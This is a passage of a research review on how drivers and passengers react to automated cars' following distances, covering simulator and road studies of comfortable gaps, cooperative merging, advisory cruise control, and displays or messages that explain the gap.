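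Research on manual driving gives some support to the finding about lorries, although earlier studies disagree. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) reports that drivers in a simulator spent 28.3% of their time behind cars at gaps under 1.5 s, but only 13.2% of their time behind lorries. At 100 km/h, the students in Siebert and Wallis's study rated 1.5 s as just comfortable behind a car (52%) and uncomfortable behind a lorry (44%). A target gap broadcast to a whole segment of motorway does not account for this difference.

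Speed mattered in the 2019 experiment, although it had hardly mattered in 2014. Siebert concludes in a dissertation on this line of work that the preferred time gap is constant across speeds when people drive or steer, and falls with speed when the car does everything. Loss of control may be the cause, but the 2019 experiment had no condition in which people kept control, and it differed from the 2014 experiment in other ways. It used a different road for each speed instead of the same rural road throughout, and ten-second scenes and a lever instead of one-minute trials and questionnaires. Speed also had some effect in 2014, when the students judged a 1.5 s gap more harshly at 50 km/h than at 100 km/h.

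### Comfortable and minimally safe gaps on the road

Simulators leave out real danger and most of the nuisance of other traffic. For the Federal Highway Administration's *Preferred Following Distance as a Function of Speed* (2022), 24 drivers followed a lead car around a 50-mile route near Washington, D.C., that covered nine speeds from 25 to 65 mph (40 to 105 km/h). Each drove the route once by hand and once with ACC at its shortest setting. On the manual trip, the researchers recorded each driver's usual gap and, at other points, asked the driver to briefly move up to the shortest gap that felt safe.

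The ordinary gap was only about 0.35 to 0.39 s longer than the shortest safe one, and the difference was much the same at all speeds. People evidently keep only a small margin, and an automated car set to follow half a second closer than the driver normally does would exceed it.

On the ACC trip, drivers rated the gap about once a minute. Above 40 mph the system kept a gap of roughly 1.4 s. Below that it kept a fixed distance of about 24 m, or 2.1 s at 25 mph. Of 804 ratings, 584 (73%) were "comfortable", 137 (17%) were some degree of "too far" and 83 (10%) were some degree of "too close". The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Study on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023), a summary of the same study, reports that nearly 80% of drivers were comfortable, which is higher than these counts support. The average rating is also slightly too favorable to ACC, because the researchers dropped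 one recruit who strongly resisted using it.

At 45 mph, the share of drivers who were comfortable with the gap fell to 56%. About a third found it too large and 15% found it too small, although they were judging practically the same distance in the same car.

Most drivers who disliked the ACC's gap wanted it shorter, yet at most speeds they kept slightly longer gaps than the ACC when driving manually. The Federal Highway Administration says this suggests that drivers' opinions about a gap need not match their behaviour. The complaints may also mean that people object to long gaps more on real roads than in Siebert's simulator, where nobody complained about 4.0 s. The test used only the shortest setting, so it doesn't show how drivers would react to a commanded 2.0 s gap at motorway speed.

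### Whether people want the gap they keep themselves

Recent simulator studies suggest that many people want an automated car to leave more room than they leave themselves, so a car that copied its owner's habit might still have to explain its gap. In *From Manual to Automated Driving*, Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025) had 28 people drive by hand, define their ideal gap for adaptive cruise control (ACC), and then choose from three fixed settings. They generally wanted a longer gap from the ACC than they kept by hand. The difference varied with their driving style, their manual gap and how conscientious they were.

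Saljoqi and colleagues also found that trust in automated vehicles rose with exposure to ACC, but drivers felt less safe when the available settings didn't match their preference. A study that measured only trust would have missed this drop in perceived safety.

In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) of the German Aerospace Center had 14 people use a screen to adjust how an automated car drove on the motorway. With their settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had by hand, and it left longer gaps. But everyone drove by hand first, so practice and fatigue may have contributed to these differences. Participants also used the screen to set the gap at which the car began to overtake, so the longer average gap may partly reflect how the software used that setting.

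People may also recognise a driving style as their own without finding it the most comfortable. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) replayed recordings of a cautious and an assertive human driver to 24 people in an automated simulator. The group as a whole found the cautious drive more comfortable, but those who scored high on sensation seeking rated the assertive drive as more natural, which the researchers defined as closest to one's own driving. The two drives differed in many respects, so the result is only indirect evidence about following distance.

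In *Tradeoffs between safe/comfortable headways versus mobility-enhancing headways in an automated driving environment*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much shorter than their own gap drivers will tolerate, in a pilot with male students at Purdue University. Each student first drove manually ten times to establish his comfortable distance. A simulated level 3 car then followed at that distance or at one or two standard deviations either side of it. After each run, the student said whether he had felt discomfort and, if so, whether he had wanted to take over. The researchers estimated that gaps could be up to 5 to 9% shorter than the students' own without causing discomfort. For someone who keeps 1.4 s, that is a cut of about 0.1 s, whereas joining a CACC string at 0.6 s would cut the gap by 57%.

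Drivers began to feel uncomfortable at longer distances than those at which they wanted to take over, so they tolerated some gaps they disliked. Students who described themselves as cautious wanted to take over at longer distances than other students did.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study* (2017), an earlier simulator study, came closer to testing a commanded gap because the researchers assigned it. The 93 drivers first followed a car as closely as they ever would. Half of these gaps were below about 0.8 s, but a few drivers stayed more than 5 s back. The researchers used a cutoff of 0.91 s to divide the drivers into those who preferred near following and those who preferred far following. They then gave each driver a simulated CACC car with a gap of 0.6 or 1.1 s, regardless of preference.

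A mismatch between the assigned gap and the driver's preferred gap made little difference. Mental workload did not depend on the assigned gap or on whether it suited the driver. When another car merged in front, drivers at 0.6 s held a foot over the brake more often than those at 1.1 s, and drivers who preferred close following did this as often as the others. Only three people braked. All three preferred longer gaps and two had been assigned the short one, but three cases are too few to support a conclusion. The researchers never asked whether people liked the assigned gap, and a minimum gap is an odd measure of preference, so the study may have missed some dissatisfaction.

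Passengers also disliked close following in a simulator. In a pilot for their work on passenger assistance, Ittner and colleagues drove nine people at a short and a long gap. During steady following, average discomfort was 9.0 at the short gap and 5.9 at the long one. With braking, the scores were 11.6 and 5.1, so the difference roughly doubled. Experiments with only steady following, such as Siebert's, may therefore underestimate how unpleasant a short gap is when braking is involved.

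### Closer following after the automation hands back

Even a gap that people dislike can change how they drive. Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, tested this in a motion-based simulator at the University of Leeds. The 28 drivers analysed first drove manually behind a car through a town. The automation then took over for about five minutes at a time, keeping a gap of either 0.5 or 1.5 s, before handing control back. Some drivers watched the road during automation, as at level 2, while others played a search game on a screen, as at level 3.

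When driving manually, people kept a gap of 3.78 s before automation and an average of 2.7 s afterwards. Practice may explain part of that drop, because the 3.78 s gap came from everyone's first drive, when gaps were unusually long, and no comparison group drove manually throughout. Years earlier, TNO researchers found that people drove faster after automatic guidance, but likewise could not tell whether the guidance or the time in the simulator was responsible.

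The comparison between the two automated gaps is more reliable, because Louw and colleagues varied the order of the gaps. Drivers shortened their own gap by 1.25 s after riding at 0.5 s, and by 0.9 s after riding at 1.5 s. The effect was larger when the lead car was still there at the handover. The effect was the same whether drivers had watched the road or played the game.

After riding at a 0.5 s gap, 84% of these drivers disagreed that the system had kept a safe distance, whereas 76% thought that 1.5 s was safe. Hardly anyone wanted the system to follow more closely at either gap.

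Louw and colleagues conclude that drivers were unaware of the change in their own behaviour, and the evidence for this is suggestive. Drivers did not agree on whether the automation had changed how they drove, and their answers did not match their measured gaps. After the 0.5 s ride, 92% denied having kept the same distance as the system. They were right, because their own gap was still around 2.5 s, although this answer is sometimes read as a lack of insight. They probably did not notice that they had drifted from one comfortable distance to a shorter one.

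Researchers therefore shouldn't judge an automated car's following distance only by whether people like it. Drivers at Leeds rejected a 0.5 s gap but still followed more closely after experiencing it. If this shift continued over months, people could give better ratings to a gap they now dislike because their standards had slipped, even though the gap was no safer. A researcher who had added explanations in the meantime might wrongly credit them for the higher ratings.

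The crash at the end of the 2017 highway study supports the same conclusion. Drivers had to brake for a pile-up that had been out of sight. Those assigned a 0.6 s gap reacted about two seconds sooner than those assigned 1.1 s, but 35 of 44 hit the car in front, compared with 30 of 49 at the longer gap. Drivers who preferred close following were not detectably less likely to crash, so this evidence doesn't suggest that people who are comfortable at 0.6 s handle it any better.

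### What a comfort threshold would mean for explanations

The experiments suggest that changes in following distance tend to need little explanation when the gap stays comfortable, and that explanation tends to help little when the gap becomes uncomfortably short. Even if comfort had a sharp threshold, the experiments would not show that explanations are never needed above it or never help below it.

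At 100 km/h in clear weather, Siebert and Wallis's medians put comfort at roughly neutral for a gap of about 1.2 s and at 58% for 2.0 s, so a car that drops back from the first gap to the second should not make people less comfortable. But comfort with a steady gap is only part of how people react. In 17% of ratings on real roads, people judged even the shortest ACC setting too far, which suggests that some would be irritated by a longer gap and that a message explaining it would need to address this. Experiments that count how often people override gaps lengthened for the sake of other traffic are a better guide to that irritation.

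When the car closes the gap again, the same occupant returns to the neutral point, so the message that the queue has cleared could matter more than the message that announced the queue.

Interpolating between the medians at 0.5 and 1.0 s gives a comfort rating of about 16% for a drop to 0.6 s at 100 km/h, so a message would have to add 34 points just to reach neutral. That is twice the 17 points gained at 1.0 s by replacing the lorry ahead with a car. Clearing the fog at 1.0 s added only 7 points.

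Even so, this discomfort can change. The students had ten seconds to judge and no reason to think that their car could react faster than a person. TNO's participants accepted 0.70 s when they came to it from an even shorter gap, and drivers in a road trial of CACC chose 0.6 or 0.7 s for most of the time they were following. Familiarity, control over the setting and knowledge of the radio link could each have helped people accept these gaps. No one has tested whether giving a reason for the gap could also help.

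Explanations can probably improve ratings most at intermediate gaps. At 100 km/h and 1.0 s, the median rating was 42%, and a message that helped as much as clearing the fog would bring it almost to neutral. Many drivers at this gap may be in the range that Li, Chen and colleagues identified, where they are uncomfortable but don't yet want to take over. An experiment could test this by giving drivers the same explanation at gaps of 0.6, 1.0 and 2.0 s. If the explanation mainly changes ratings at 1.0 s, the bend in the comfort curve is a useful guide to when a car should explain its following distance.

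Reporting only averages would not be enough, because drivers at 45 mph who found a gap too large need a different message from those who found the same gap too small. "Keeping more distance for safety" might reassure drivers who found the gap too small but annoy those who found it too large.

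## Experiments on gap and speed changes made for other traffic

When an automated car slows to let another car merge, its occupants lose a few seconds to help a stranger. Researchers have studied this trade-off both in cars that slow down by themselves and in ordinary cars with a display that advises the driver to slow down or leave more room. These experiments resemble a commanded gap more closely than the comfort experiments do, because the change happens during the drive and mainly benefits other people. None of them isolates the effect of giving a reason for a change in the occupant's own following distance.

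### Slowing down so that another car can merge

Merging onto a busy motorway is hard for an automated car, because human drivers often squeeze into gaps that the law does not allow it to use. One proposal is for two connected cars to arrange the merge by radio, with the car already on the motorway adjusting its speed to leave enough room at the slip road. In *User expectations for an automated motorway access assistant system*, Ehrhardt, Martin and colleagues (2024) tested how 41 people, aged 28 on average, reacted to this in a simulated level 3 car at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

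The experiment had a 2 × 3 × 2 design, and every participant experienced all the conditions. The interface was on or off. The car that made room kept its speed within 110–130, 90–110 or 70–90 km/h on a stretch with a limit of 130 km/h. The participant sat either in that car or in the one that merged. In each of the six laps, participants first merged with another car's help, then passed a second slip road and slowed to let another car merge.

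Ehrhardt and colleagues measured acceptance by asking participants after each cooperation how satisfied they were with it. A machine voice asked the question, and participants answered on a five-point scale. The researchers also counted how often participants overrode the car. They had told participants to take control whenever they felt unsafe or disliked what the car was doing, and to hand it back shortly afterwards.

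Acceptance fell as the slowing increased (F(2, 80) = 35.08, p < 0.001). Participants on the motorway drove past the slip road 82 times in each speed band. They overrode the car 3 times (4%) in the fastest band, 15 times (18%) in the middle band and 19 times (23%) in the slowest. When they were merging, and so benefited themselves, they took over only 3 times in all. Their ratings followed the same pattern, except that in the fastest band they were about as satisfied with helping as with receiving help.

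The delay was small. If the car averaged the middle of its band, each kilometre took about 2, 8 or 17 seconds longer than at the speed limit. Of the 41 participants, 22 never overrode the car, and 85% of the drives past the slip road went ahead without interruption. Participants were more patient than the original technology acceptance model would suggest for a system that helps somebody else, but they were in a simulator and did not have to arrive anywhere on time.

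A change of gap usually inconveniences occupants even less than the mildest slowing at Karlsruhe. Unless cars cutting into the longer gap annoy them, most occupants would probably not override the change even without a message. This makes it hard to test explanations by counting overrides. To show that a message halves an override rate of 4%, an experiment would need more than a thousand drives with the message and as many without it.

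### What the interface changed

The Karlsruhe interface showed a symbol and a line of text between the speedometer and the rev counter, accompanied by short beeps. It announced that the car was looking for a cooperation partner, then that cooperation was under way, and finally displayed a thank-you. The interface made no difference to acceptance ratings (p = 0.967), but trust in the automation was higher with it and distrust was lower.

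The interface also reduced overrides. *Please let me merge* (Ehrhardt, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that includes the experiment, gives the numbers for each band. These numbers cover both roles, including the three overrides that happened while merging.

| Speed of the car making room | Overrides without interface | Overrides with interface | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110–130 km/h | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
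| 90–110 km/h | 13 | 3 | 0.006 |
| 70–90 km/h | 13 | 6 | 0.065 |

The p-values do not support Ehrhardt and colleagues' conclusion that the interface reduced overrides only in the middle band. In that band, they are consistent with 11 instances in which a participant overrode the car only without the interface and 1 in which the participant did so only with it. The same calculation for the slowest band gives 9 and 2, which is too similar to show that the interface worked in one band and failed in the other.

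It is less clear how the interface worked. During the cooperation, the text also asked the occupant not to take over, and some people may simply have complied. Participants without the interface also knew why the car might slow, because the researchers had explained the assistant to everyone before the test drive and the car slowed near the same slip road on every lap. However, they had no confirmation at that moment that the car was slowing for that reason.

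Ehrhardt's dissertation describes the interface as displaying the reason for the change of speed, but the participants seem to have found it incomplete. Of three possible additions, they rated "reason for vehicle speed adjustment" the most helpful (4.00 out of 5), ahead of a map showing the other car (3.57) and that car's speed (3.38). A message that cooperation is under way leaves out which car is involved and why the speed has to be 80 km/h and not 110. Five people also asked for more help identifying the other car, and four wanted a countdown to the end.

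The fact that people want a reason is weak evidence that giving them one would change what they do. They rated the proposed reason lower than the symbol (4.39) and the text (4.17) they already had. When those who had taken over explained why, they mentioned the car being too slow 12 times, the car being too close to other vehicles 5 times, and not understanding its behaviour only twice. Most of these people already knew what bothered them, though a fuller explanation might make a slow car easier to tolerate.

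### Why trust rose and acceptance did not

Ehrhardt and colleagues suggest several reasons why the interface left acceptance unchanged. The most convincing is that people answered the satisfaction question by thinking about the speed, which the interface did not change. The researchers also suggest that the interface may have offered too little relevant information, so people ignored it. That is hard to reconcile with the higher trust, the drop in overrides, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for how easy the system was to understand. Another suggestion is that people may have relied on the car so completely that they needed no information, but nearly half of them overrode it at least once.

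The two measures also differed in scope, since participants rated their satisfaction with a single manoeuvre that had just ended but their trust in the system as a whole. An interface can make a system seem more competent without making a slow stretch of driving more pleasant. At the end of the session, participants gave the version with the interface a much higher overall rating (t(40) = 9.26), though by then they knew which feature they were comparing and could guess what the researchers hoped to hear.

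If the same split occurs with following distance, the result will depend largely on which question researchers ask. They may conclude that explanations do nothing if they ask occupants only how they liked each change of gap, or that explanations solve the problem if they ask only about trust.

### Returning a favour

In the dissertation, Ehrhardt interprets the participants' patience as reciprocal altruism, in which people accept a small disadvantage because they expect others to do the same for them. The experiment's design favoured this motive, because on each lap participants received the favour before they had to return it, and the other car never refused. Since no group made room without also receiving the favour, the results cannot separate reciprocity from ordinary politeness or a wish to please the researchers. Ehrhardt notes that participants had received only a brief explanation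 of the benefits, which was enough for them to accept a small loss of speed but not a larger one. For larger losses, Ehrhardt raises the possibility of incentives such as credits or payments.

In two earlier simulator experiments in the dissertation, one in Germany and a repeat in the UK, participants mostly rated another car as more cooperative when it slowed than when it accelerated or held its speed. The exception was UK participants who were themselves merging. They rated a car that held its speed as slightly less cooperative than one that slowed or accelerated, but said afterwards that they would prefer it to hold its speed. Ehrhardt concludes that researchers need to let people experience a situation as well as ask about it. The same applies to surveys that ask people how they would react to a longer gap.

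A gap left to smooth traffic gives people much less to reciprocate than a gap left for a merging car. An occupant can see the merging car and that it needs room. The drivers who benefit from smoother traffic are behind her, and she will probably never notice that they brake less. She also benefits when cars further ahead leave such gaps, but she sees only that traffic keeps moving.

### Advice and command

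Dutch researchers faced this problem with Connected Cruise Control, which, despite its name, only advised drivers. Through a portable device, it recommended a speed, following distance and lane, with the aim of preventing jams on busy motorways. Risto, Martens and Wilschut (2010) explain in *Introduction to the Connected Cruise Control and Related Human Factors Considerations* that advice avoids some of the problems of automated assistance but can distract drivers and add to their workload.

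When a system only advises a change of gap, the driver has to agree to each change and make it herself, whereas a system that controls the gap makes the change unless she overrides it. A driver with no strong feelings will therefore leave the advice unused but let the automatic changes happen, since neither requires her to do anything.

An explanation that accompanies advice has to persuade people to act, while one that accompanies a command has to persuade a minority not to override it. In the two slower bands at Karlsruhe, people without the interface took over on about a third of laps, so a message could have changed the outcome on those laps at most. Experiments with advice can show which reasons people find convincing, but they are poor predictors of how many people would override a command.

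Occupants can also leave a change in place without agreeing to it. In the slowest band at Karlsruhe, more than three quarters of the drives went ahead without an override, even though acceptance was at its lowest. An occupant who puts up with a series of unwelcome changes may eventually switch the whole function off, which a 90-minute experiment cannot detect.

### Keeping an advised gap

Following advice about headway also takes skill. Risto and Martens (2011), in *Assessing drivers ability to carry out headway advice in motorway car driving*, had 20 people adjust their gap to the car ahead nine times in a simulator. Half received the target as a time and half as a distance, and the two groups were equally accurate. Accuracy fell as speed rose and varied widely between drivers.

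In *Supporting driver headway choice* (2014), from the same project, 20 drivers tried to reach a gap of 2 s at 50, 80 and 100 km/h, starting from either closer or further away. Ten of them heard a sound as they crossed the correct distance. These ten were more accurate than the others when closing up but less accurate when dropping back. Perhaps drivers closing in on another car react to the sound at once, while those dropping back see no harm in drifting a little further.

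An automated car can keep a 2.0 s gap without such help. But people who struggle to set this gap themselves are also unlikely to notice whether the car is keeping it, so they may accept or reject a message such as "keeping 2 seconds" without being able to check it.

Asking drivers to lengthen their gaps can work. Ehrhardt and colleagues cite a simulator experiment with 64 participants in which safety distances improved significantly when signals told drivers in the right-hand lane to slow down and leave room for merging traffic. The signals stood beside a slip road, where the reason for the request was obvious.

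During the first road test of Connected Cruise Control, Risto and Martens (2013), in *Factors influencing compliance to tactical driver advice*, recorded drivers thinking aloud about the system's messages and used the transcripts to identify factors that might affect compliance. This method produces hypotheses but does not show how much each factor matters. TRAIL's *Cooperative In-Vehicle Advice* (2014), a summary of Risto's doctoral thesis from a Dutch research school, reports that drivers were generally able to follow advice on speed, gap and lane, but that several factors could make them unwilling to. They valued accurate information about the traffic ahead, which, according to TRAIL, can improve both acceptance and compliance. This gives some support for messages like "queue ahead", provided they are accurate.

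### What drivers believe about everyone else

One car that follows in-car advice does little for traffic, so its driver depends on others to follow it too. Risto and Martens (2013), in *Assessing driver's ability to estimate compliance rates to in-car, advisory driver support*, describe this as a social dilemma in which everyone gains if most drivers comply, but each driver does best by ignoring the advice while others keep traffic smooth. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, Dutch drivers said they would cooperate if others did, and asked for the system to be compulsory.

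Risto and Martens therefore tested whether drivers can tell how many others are following the advice. They put 42 experienced drivers, aged 54 on average, in simulated traffic in which 10, 50 or 90% of the other vehicles complied. Near a merge, for example, a compliant vehicle with a gap under 2 s lengthened it by half. After each drive, participants estimated the share of vehicles that had complied. Half the participants knew only the general aim of the system. The rest had also read about the advice for each type of location and seen diagrams of the paths compliant vehicles would take.

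| Actual compliance | Average estimate, general aim only | Average estimate, detailed information |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 20% |
| 50% | 38% | 23% |
| 90% | about 37% | about 26% |

The figures in the last row follow from the average errors that Risto and Martens report. Neither group could tell high compliance from low. Traffic mostly kept moving at all three levels, and the researchers suggest that the less informed drivers took this as a sign of cooperation. The better informed drivers looked for specific behaviour but seldom recognised it.

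Risto and Martens recommend giving drivers no additional information about how such systems work, because people who overestimate compliance may be more willing to comply themselves. The experiment did not test this link, since participants only estimated compliance and never had to decide whether to follow any advice. The recommendation also depends on keeping drivers mistaken. Informed drivers' estimates were much more accurate than uninformed drivers' at 10% compliance, but less accurate at 90%.

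An honest message could give drivers information about other cars that these drivers could not see. A road operator that sends the same target gap to every equipped car could count how many are following it, and each car could display "most cars here are keeping this distance". If people cooperate more when others do, as the theory of conditional cooperation holds, this should reduce overrides. When only one car in twenty has the system, however, the true figure might discourage people, and the operator would be tempted to leave it out.

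### Fear of blame from behind

Drivers also worry about what the people behind them think. In *Lessons in Cooperation*, Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) had 16 young adults drive in a ring of 40 simulated cars, where stop-and-go waves formed. After 90 seconds, a marker on the speedometer began to show an advised speed meant to damp the waves. Participants tried nine versions, with advice ranging from slow to fast, and answered interview questions after each.

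Many drivers found advice to drive slowly counter-intuitive. They felt pressured by the line of cars in the mirror, and some feared that the drivers behind would blame them. They felt they were causing the jam they were supposed to prevent, even though they all knew the system was meant to reduce congestion. However, the display showed only a target speed and never the reason for that speed at that moment.

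Interviews with 16 volunteers from one university can reveal a motive but not how common it is. If the motive is common, it affects which explanations are likely to work. Under the technology acceptance model, the message "smoothing traffic behind you" is unlikely to succeed, but it could relieve someone who is embarrassed to hold people up. The drivers behind cannot read the message and may still flash their lights.

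An automated car might ease the embarrassment, because the occupant did not choose the speed or the gap. The car could equally make the embarrassment worse if overriding it is the only way to stop annoying people. An experiment could separate these effects by having a simulated driver move up close behind the car in half of the trials, then comparing how well the same message works with and without that driver.

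### Messages about the car ahead

The car in front can also change the following distance. In the Federal Highway Administration's *Exploring the Effects of Vehicle Automation and Cooperative Messaging on Mixed Fleet* (2024), 80 people on a closed racetrack in Virginia followed a car that drove in a fuel-saving way. At some traffic lights, the lead car slowed while the light was still green because it was about to turn red, so the participant behind saw it slow for no apparent reason.

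Half of the participants drove with ACC and half without. In each half, groups of ten received no messages, a message about the coming signal, a message about whether the lead car would stop or continue, or both. The signal message gave a reason for the lead car's behaviour, while the lead-car message described only the behaviour. The messages appeared on a phone on the dashboard about 370 m before the light.

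The messages did not raise trust in the lead car. Average trust was 77 out of 100 with them and 81 without. They affected following distance in four of the five traffic situations, though not always in the same direction. When the lead car slowed for a green light, drivers without ACC began to brake about 69 m before the junction if they saw the signal message, 61 m if they saw no message, 55 m if they saw the intent message and 54 m if they saw both. This order hints that a reason (the signal message) prepares people better than an announcement (the intent message), and that adding the announcement cancels the benefit, but each group had only ten drivers.

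The researchers also had the lead car run a red light twice, and the intent message correctly announced that the car would continue. Among drivers without ACC who received this message, trust in the messages fell to about 50 on those laps and then recovered. They apparently gave a true message a lower rating because they disapproved of what it told them. Occupants could also give a low rating to an accurate reason for a gap they dislike, and trust ratings would then mix their opinion of the decision with their judgment of the information.

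Between 40 and 75% of the drivers with ACC followed the lead car through the red light, depending on the messages they received, compared with 6 to 20% of those without ACC. The messages had no statistically detectable effect. Whether drivers had to act to keep following, which is also the main difference between command and advice, seems to have mattered far more than what the phone displayed.

### Teaching drivers about traffic waves

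A few words on a display can hardly explain why leaving more room prevents a jam. Drivers can damp a stop-and-go wave themselves by holding a nearly steady speed and letting the gap ahead grow and shrink. Mattas, Lucas-Alba and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique*, tested a course of about an hour that teaches this with short videos and a laptop simulator. Learners can watch the line of cars from above and see the cars joined by springs.

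Twelve people drove real cars in convoys of six on a 3.3 km circuit at Ispra in Italy, before and after taking the course. A researcher in the first car kept changing speed between 30 and 45 km/h, and the second car used ACC, which was intended to amplify the changes. Both times, the researchers told participants only to follow the car ahead without overtaking, and did not mention a technique.

After the course, the average distance rose from 21.2 to 26.9 m, or roughly 2.8 to 3.5 s at the drivers' speeds. Their speed varied a little less, and estimated fuel consumption fell by about 20%, while average speed did not change. But the convoy took up more road, with its average length growing from 60 to 79 m. Mattas and colleagues had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from driving the same circuit again. They describe the results of an earlier simulator test of the course,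 which did have a control group, as very positive.

These drivers chose a longer gap for themselves, which is better evidence of willingness than a rating. The researchers did not measure acceptance, so the result does not show that drivers would accept a longer gap from an automated car. The course also gave people practice and a personal chart of their fuel use and safety margins, from which they learned that they themselves could benefit, so the explanation was not the only possible cause of the change.

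The course might also make people more critical. It teaches that the gap should change continually to absorb a wave, so someone who has taken it may think a car that rigidly keeps a 2.0 s gap is driving badly. Having watched a wave from above may also help people understand the words "smoothing a traffic wave" much better. Researchers could test both possibilities by giving half of a group the course, then putting everyone in an automated car that changes its gap and displays this message. If only the trained half override the car less often than people who see no message, the message depends on knowledge that most drivers do not have.

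## Experiments that display or explain the following distance itself

The messages in the merging and traffic-wave experiments were mostly about speed. A smaller group of studies tested interfaces that show the gap itself, mark it as safe, or explain why the car is following as it is. Their subject is closer to this report's question, but most of them did not involve an instruction to change the gap.

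### A picture of the gap

Displays that show the gap continuously owe much to *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006). Seppelt and Lee wanted drivers to see ACC approaching its limits, instead of hearing a warning once it had passed them. A yellow shape on a small dashboard screen moved up as the time gap grew and down as the gap shrank. The shape became wider as the driver's car closed in faster on the car ahead, and taller as a collision came nearer. It was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver's car was closing in or keeping pace, and a trapezoid when the car ahead was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the 1.5 s gap that the system kept and its maximum braking, 0.28 g.

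Twenty-four people drove in a simulator, half of them with the display. In heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked harder than the ACC could. In rain, the radar failed to detect it for up to five seconds at a time.

In traffic, drivers with the display braked sooner and with more room left. They had no collisions, while drivers without it had five. Seppelt and Lee report a p-value of 0.025 for that difference, but an exact test on so few crashes gives about 0.06, and one driver may have had several of them. The braking data are stronger evidence.

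The display made no measurable difference in rain. Its colour faded as the rain weakened the radar, and its shape froze when the radar lost the car ahead. Seppelt and Lee think the fading made the freezing harder to notice. Drivers also tended to switch the ACC off in the rain, so they experienced few failures. Only the fading colour hinted at a cause, so the experiment gives no support for showing causes that way.

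Seppelt and Lee did not measure trust, but their results show why overrides are hard to interpret. Drivers with the display overrode the ACC more effectively, and made nine of the eleven interventions that the researchers classed as proactive responses to traffic. Except during the failures, both groups used the ACC about two thirds of the time. Treating every override as a sign of poor acceptance would have counted the display's main benefit against it. Overrides of a commanded gap could be misread in the same way. If a driver learns that the car is dropping back for a queue she knows has cleared, she is right to cancel.

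Seppelt's later dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* (2009), presented such displays as a way to convey purpose, process and performance together, and so to calibrate trust. *Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) then compared continuous feedback with separate warnings, with 48 drivers across two experiments. Drivers with continuous feedback relied on ACC more appropriately, acted before failures more often and understood the system better. A display that combined pictures and sound worked better than either alone.

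All this work concerns drivers who have to notice in time if the system fails, but a car that drops back on command has not failed. The yellow shape rising on the screen would show the driver that the gap is growing, but not whether the cause was a queue, a road operator or a faulty sensor.

A display can also change the gap people keep when driving manually. In *Enhancing Driver Car-Following Performance with a Distance and Acceleration Display*, Saffarian, de Winter and Happee (2013) put arrows on the rear window of a simulated lead car. The arrows appeared when the driver behind was closer than 1.0 s or further back than 1.5 s, and a bar showed how hard the lead car was accelerating or braking. The 12 students who used the display kept shorter and steadier gaps, without spending more time below 1.0 s. They did not find it very distracting (4.0 on a scale from 1 to 10). The arrows gave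 an instruction without a reason, but the students had already agreed to keep the gap in that range, unlike people whose car changes the gap without their agreement.

### Reassuring a passenger about the gap

Ittner and colleagues tested whether a display can make close following more bearable for a front-seat passenger. They built five devices based on their model of passenger discomfort and tried them in a fixed simulator with 40 people. Each person rode once with one device and once without, so only eight people tested each device.

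The car followed others at 120 km/h with a gap of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 s (10, 20 or 30 m). Traffic flowed steadily in half the scenes, and the car ahead braked hard in the other half. Passengers rated their discomfort from 0 to 15 after each scene. The table shows where discomfort fell significantly with each device, and how many of the eight passengers afterwards called the device very or extremely helpful against discomfort.

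| Device | Steady following | Braking | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon showing that the driver is attentive | none | 0.6 and 0.9 s | 6 of 8 |
| Bar on the road, green while the gap is safe | 0.6 s | 0.9 s | 5 of 8 |
| Button that turns the bar red to tell the driver the gap is too small | 0.3 and 0.6 s | 0.3 s | 4 of 8 |
| Bar as long as the driver's usual gap | 0.3 s | none | 4 of 8 |
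| Icons showing the driver's foot on the pedals | none | none | 4 of 8 |

With 30 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two significant results. Ittner and colleagues found eight, so some of the devices probably helped, but any one of the eight could still be due to chance. Across all devices, discomfort was lower with the device in 49% of scenes, unchanged in 30% and higher in 22%. The average reduction was about 0.3 standard deviations.

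The green bar is the closest of the five to an explanation of the gap. Ittner and colleagues told passengers that the bar would turn red if the driver could no longer react in time. They set the threshold at 0.3 s, so the bar stayed green throughout, even when the car was 10 m behind another at 120 km/h. The experiment therefore tests the effect of reassurance rather than passengers' ability to use accurate information. A carmaker that used the same threshold would be teaching people to trust a dangerous gap.

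Reassurance about the gap also seems to have had little to do with trust. Passengers who found the attention icon more helpful tended to trust the driver more (correlation 0.70), but there was no such link for the green bar (−0.13). The icon may have raised trust, or people who already trusted the driver may have found the icon easier to believe. The paper does not compare trust with and without the devices, which would have helped to show which explanation is right.

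The button was the only device that reduced discomfort when the car ahead braked at a 0.3 s gap. That fits the idea that passengers lack control as well as information. A simpler explanation is that the drivers dropped back whenever the bar turned red, and the extra room provided some of the relief. The drivers were working for the researchers, who had told them to follow the devices' feedback. Only three of the eight passengers said they would use the button in their own car, and two said they would rather speak to the driver. The button might be more popular in a car with no driver.

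An automated car could use a version of the attention icon to show that it has detected the vehicle ahead. The bar for the driver's usual gap resembles an ACC setting. However, passengers in Ittner's simulator believed that a person was driving, although an ACC function controlled the distance. People may judge information from an automated car about its own safety differently from information from an instrument that checks a human driver. The gaps were also all short, and they stayed constant within a scene until somebody braked. The results therefore apply best to a passenger whose car joins a CACC string at 0.6 s, and hardly at all to one whose car drops back to 2.0 s.

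### A spoken reason for the way the car follows

A message in words can give a reason, unlike a coloured bar. In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) showed 270 people simulated videos, 15 to 25 seconds long, of the view from inside an automated car. Each person saw one scenario (vehicle following, a lane change or emergency braking) three times, with a different message each time, both spoken and written. The order was random.

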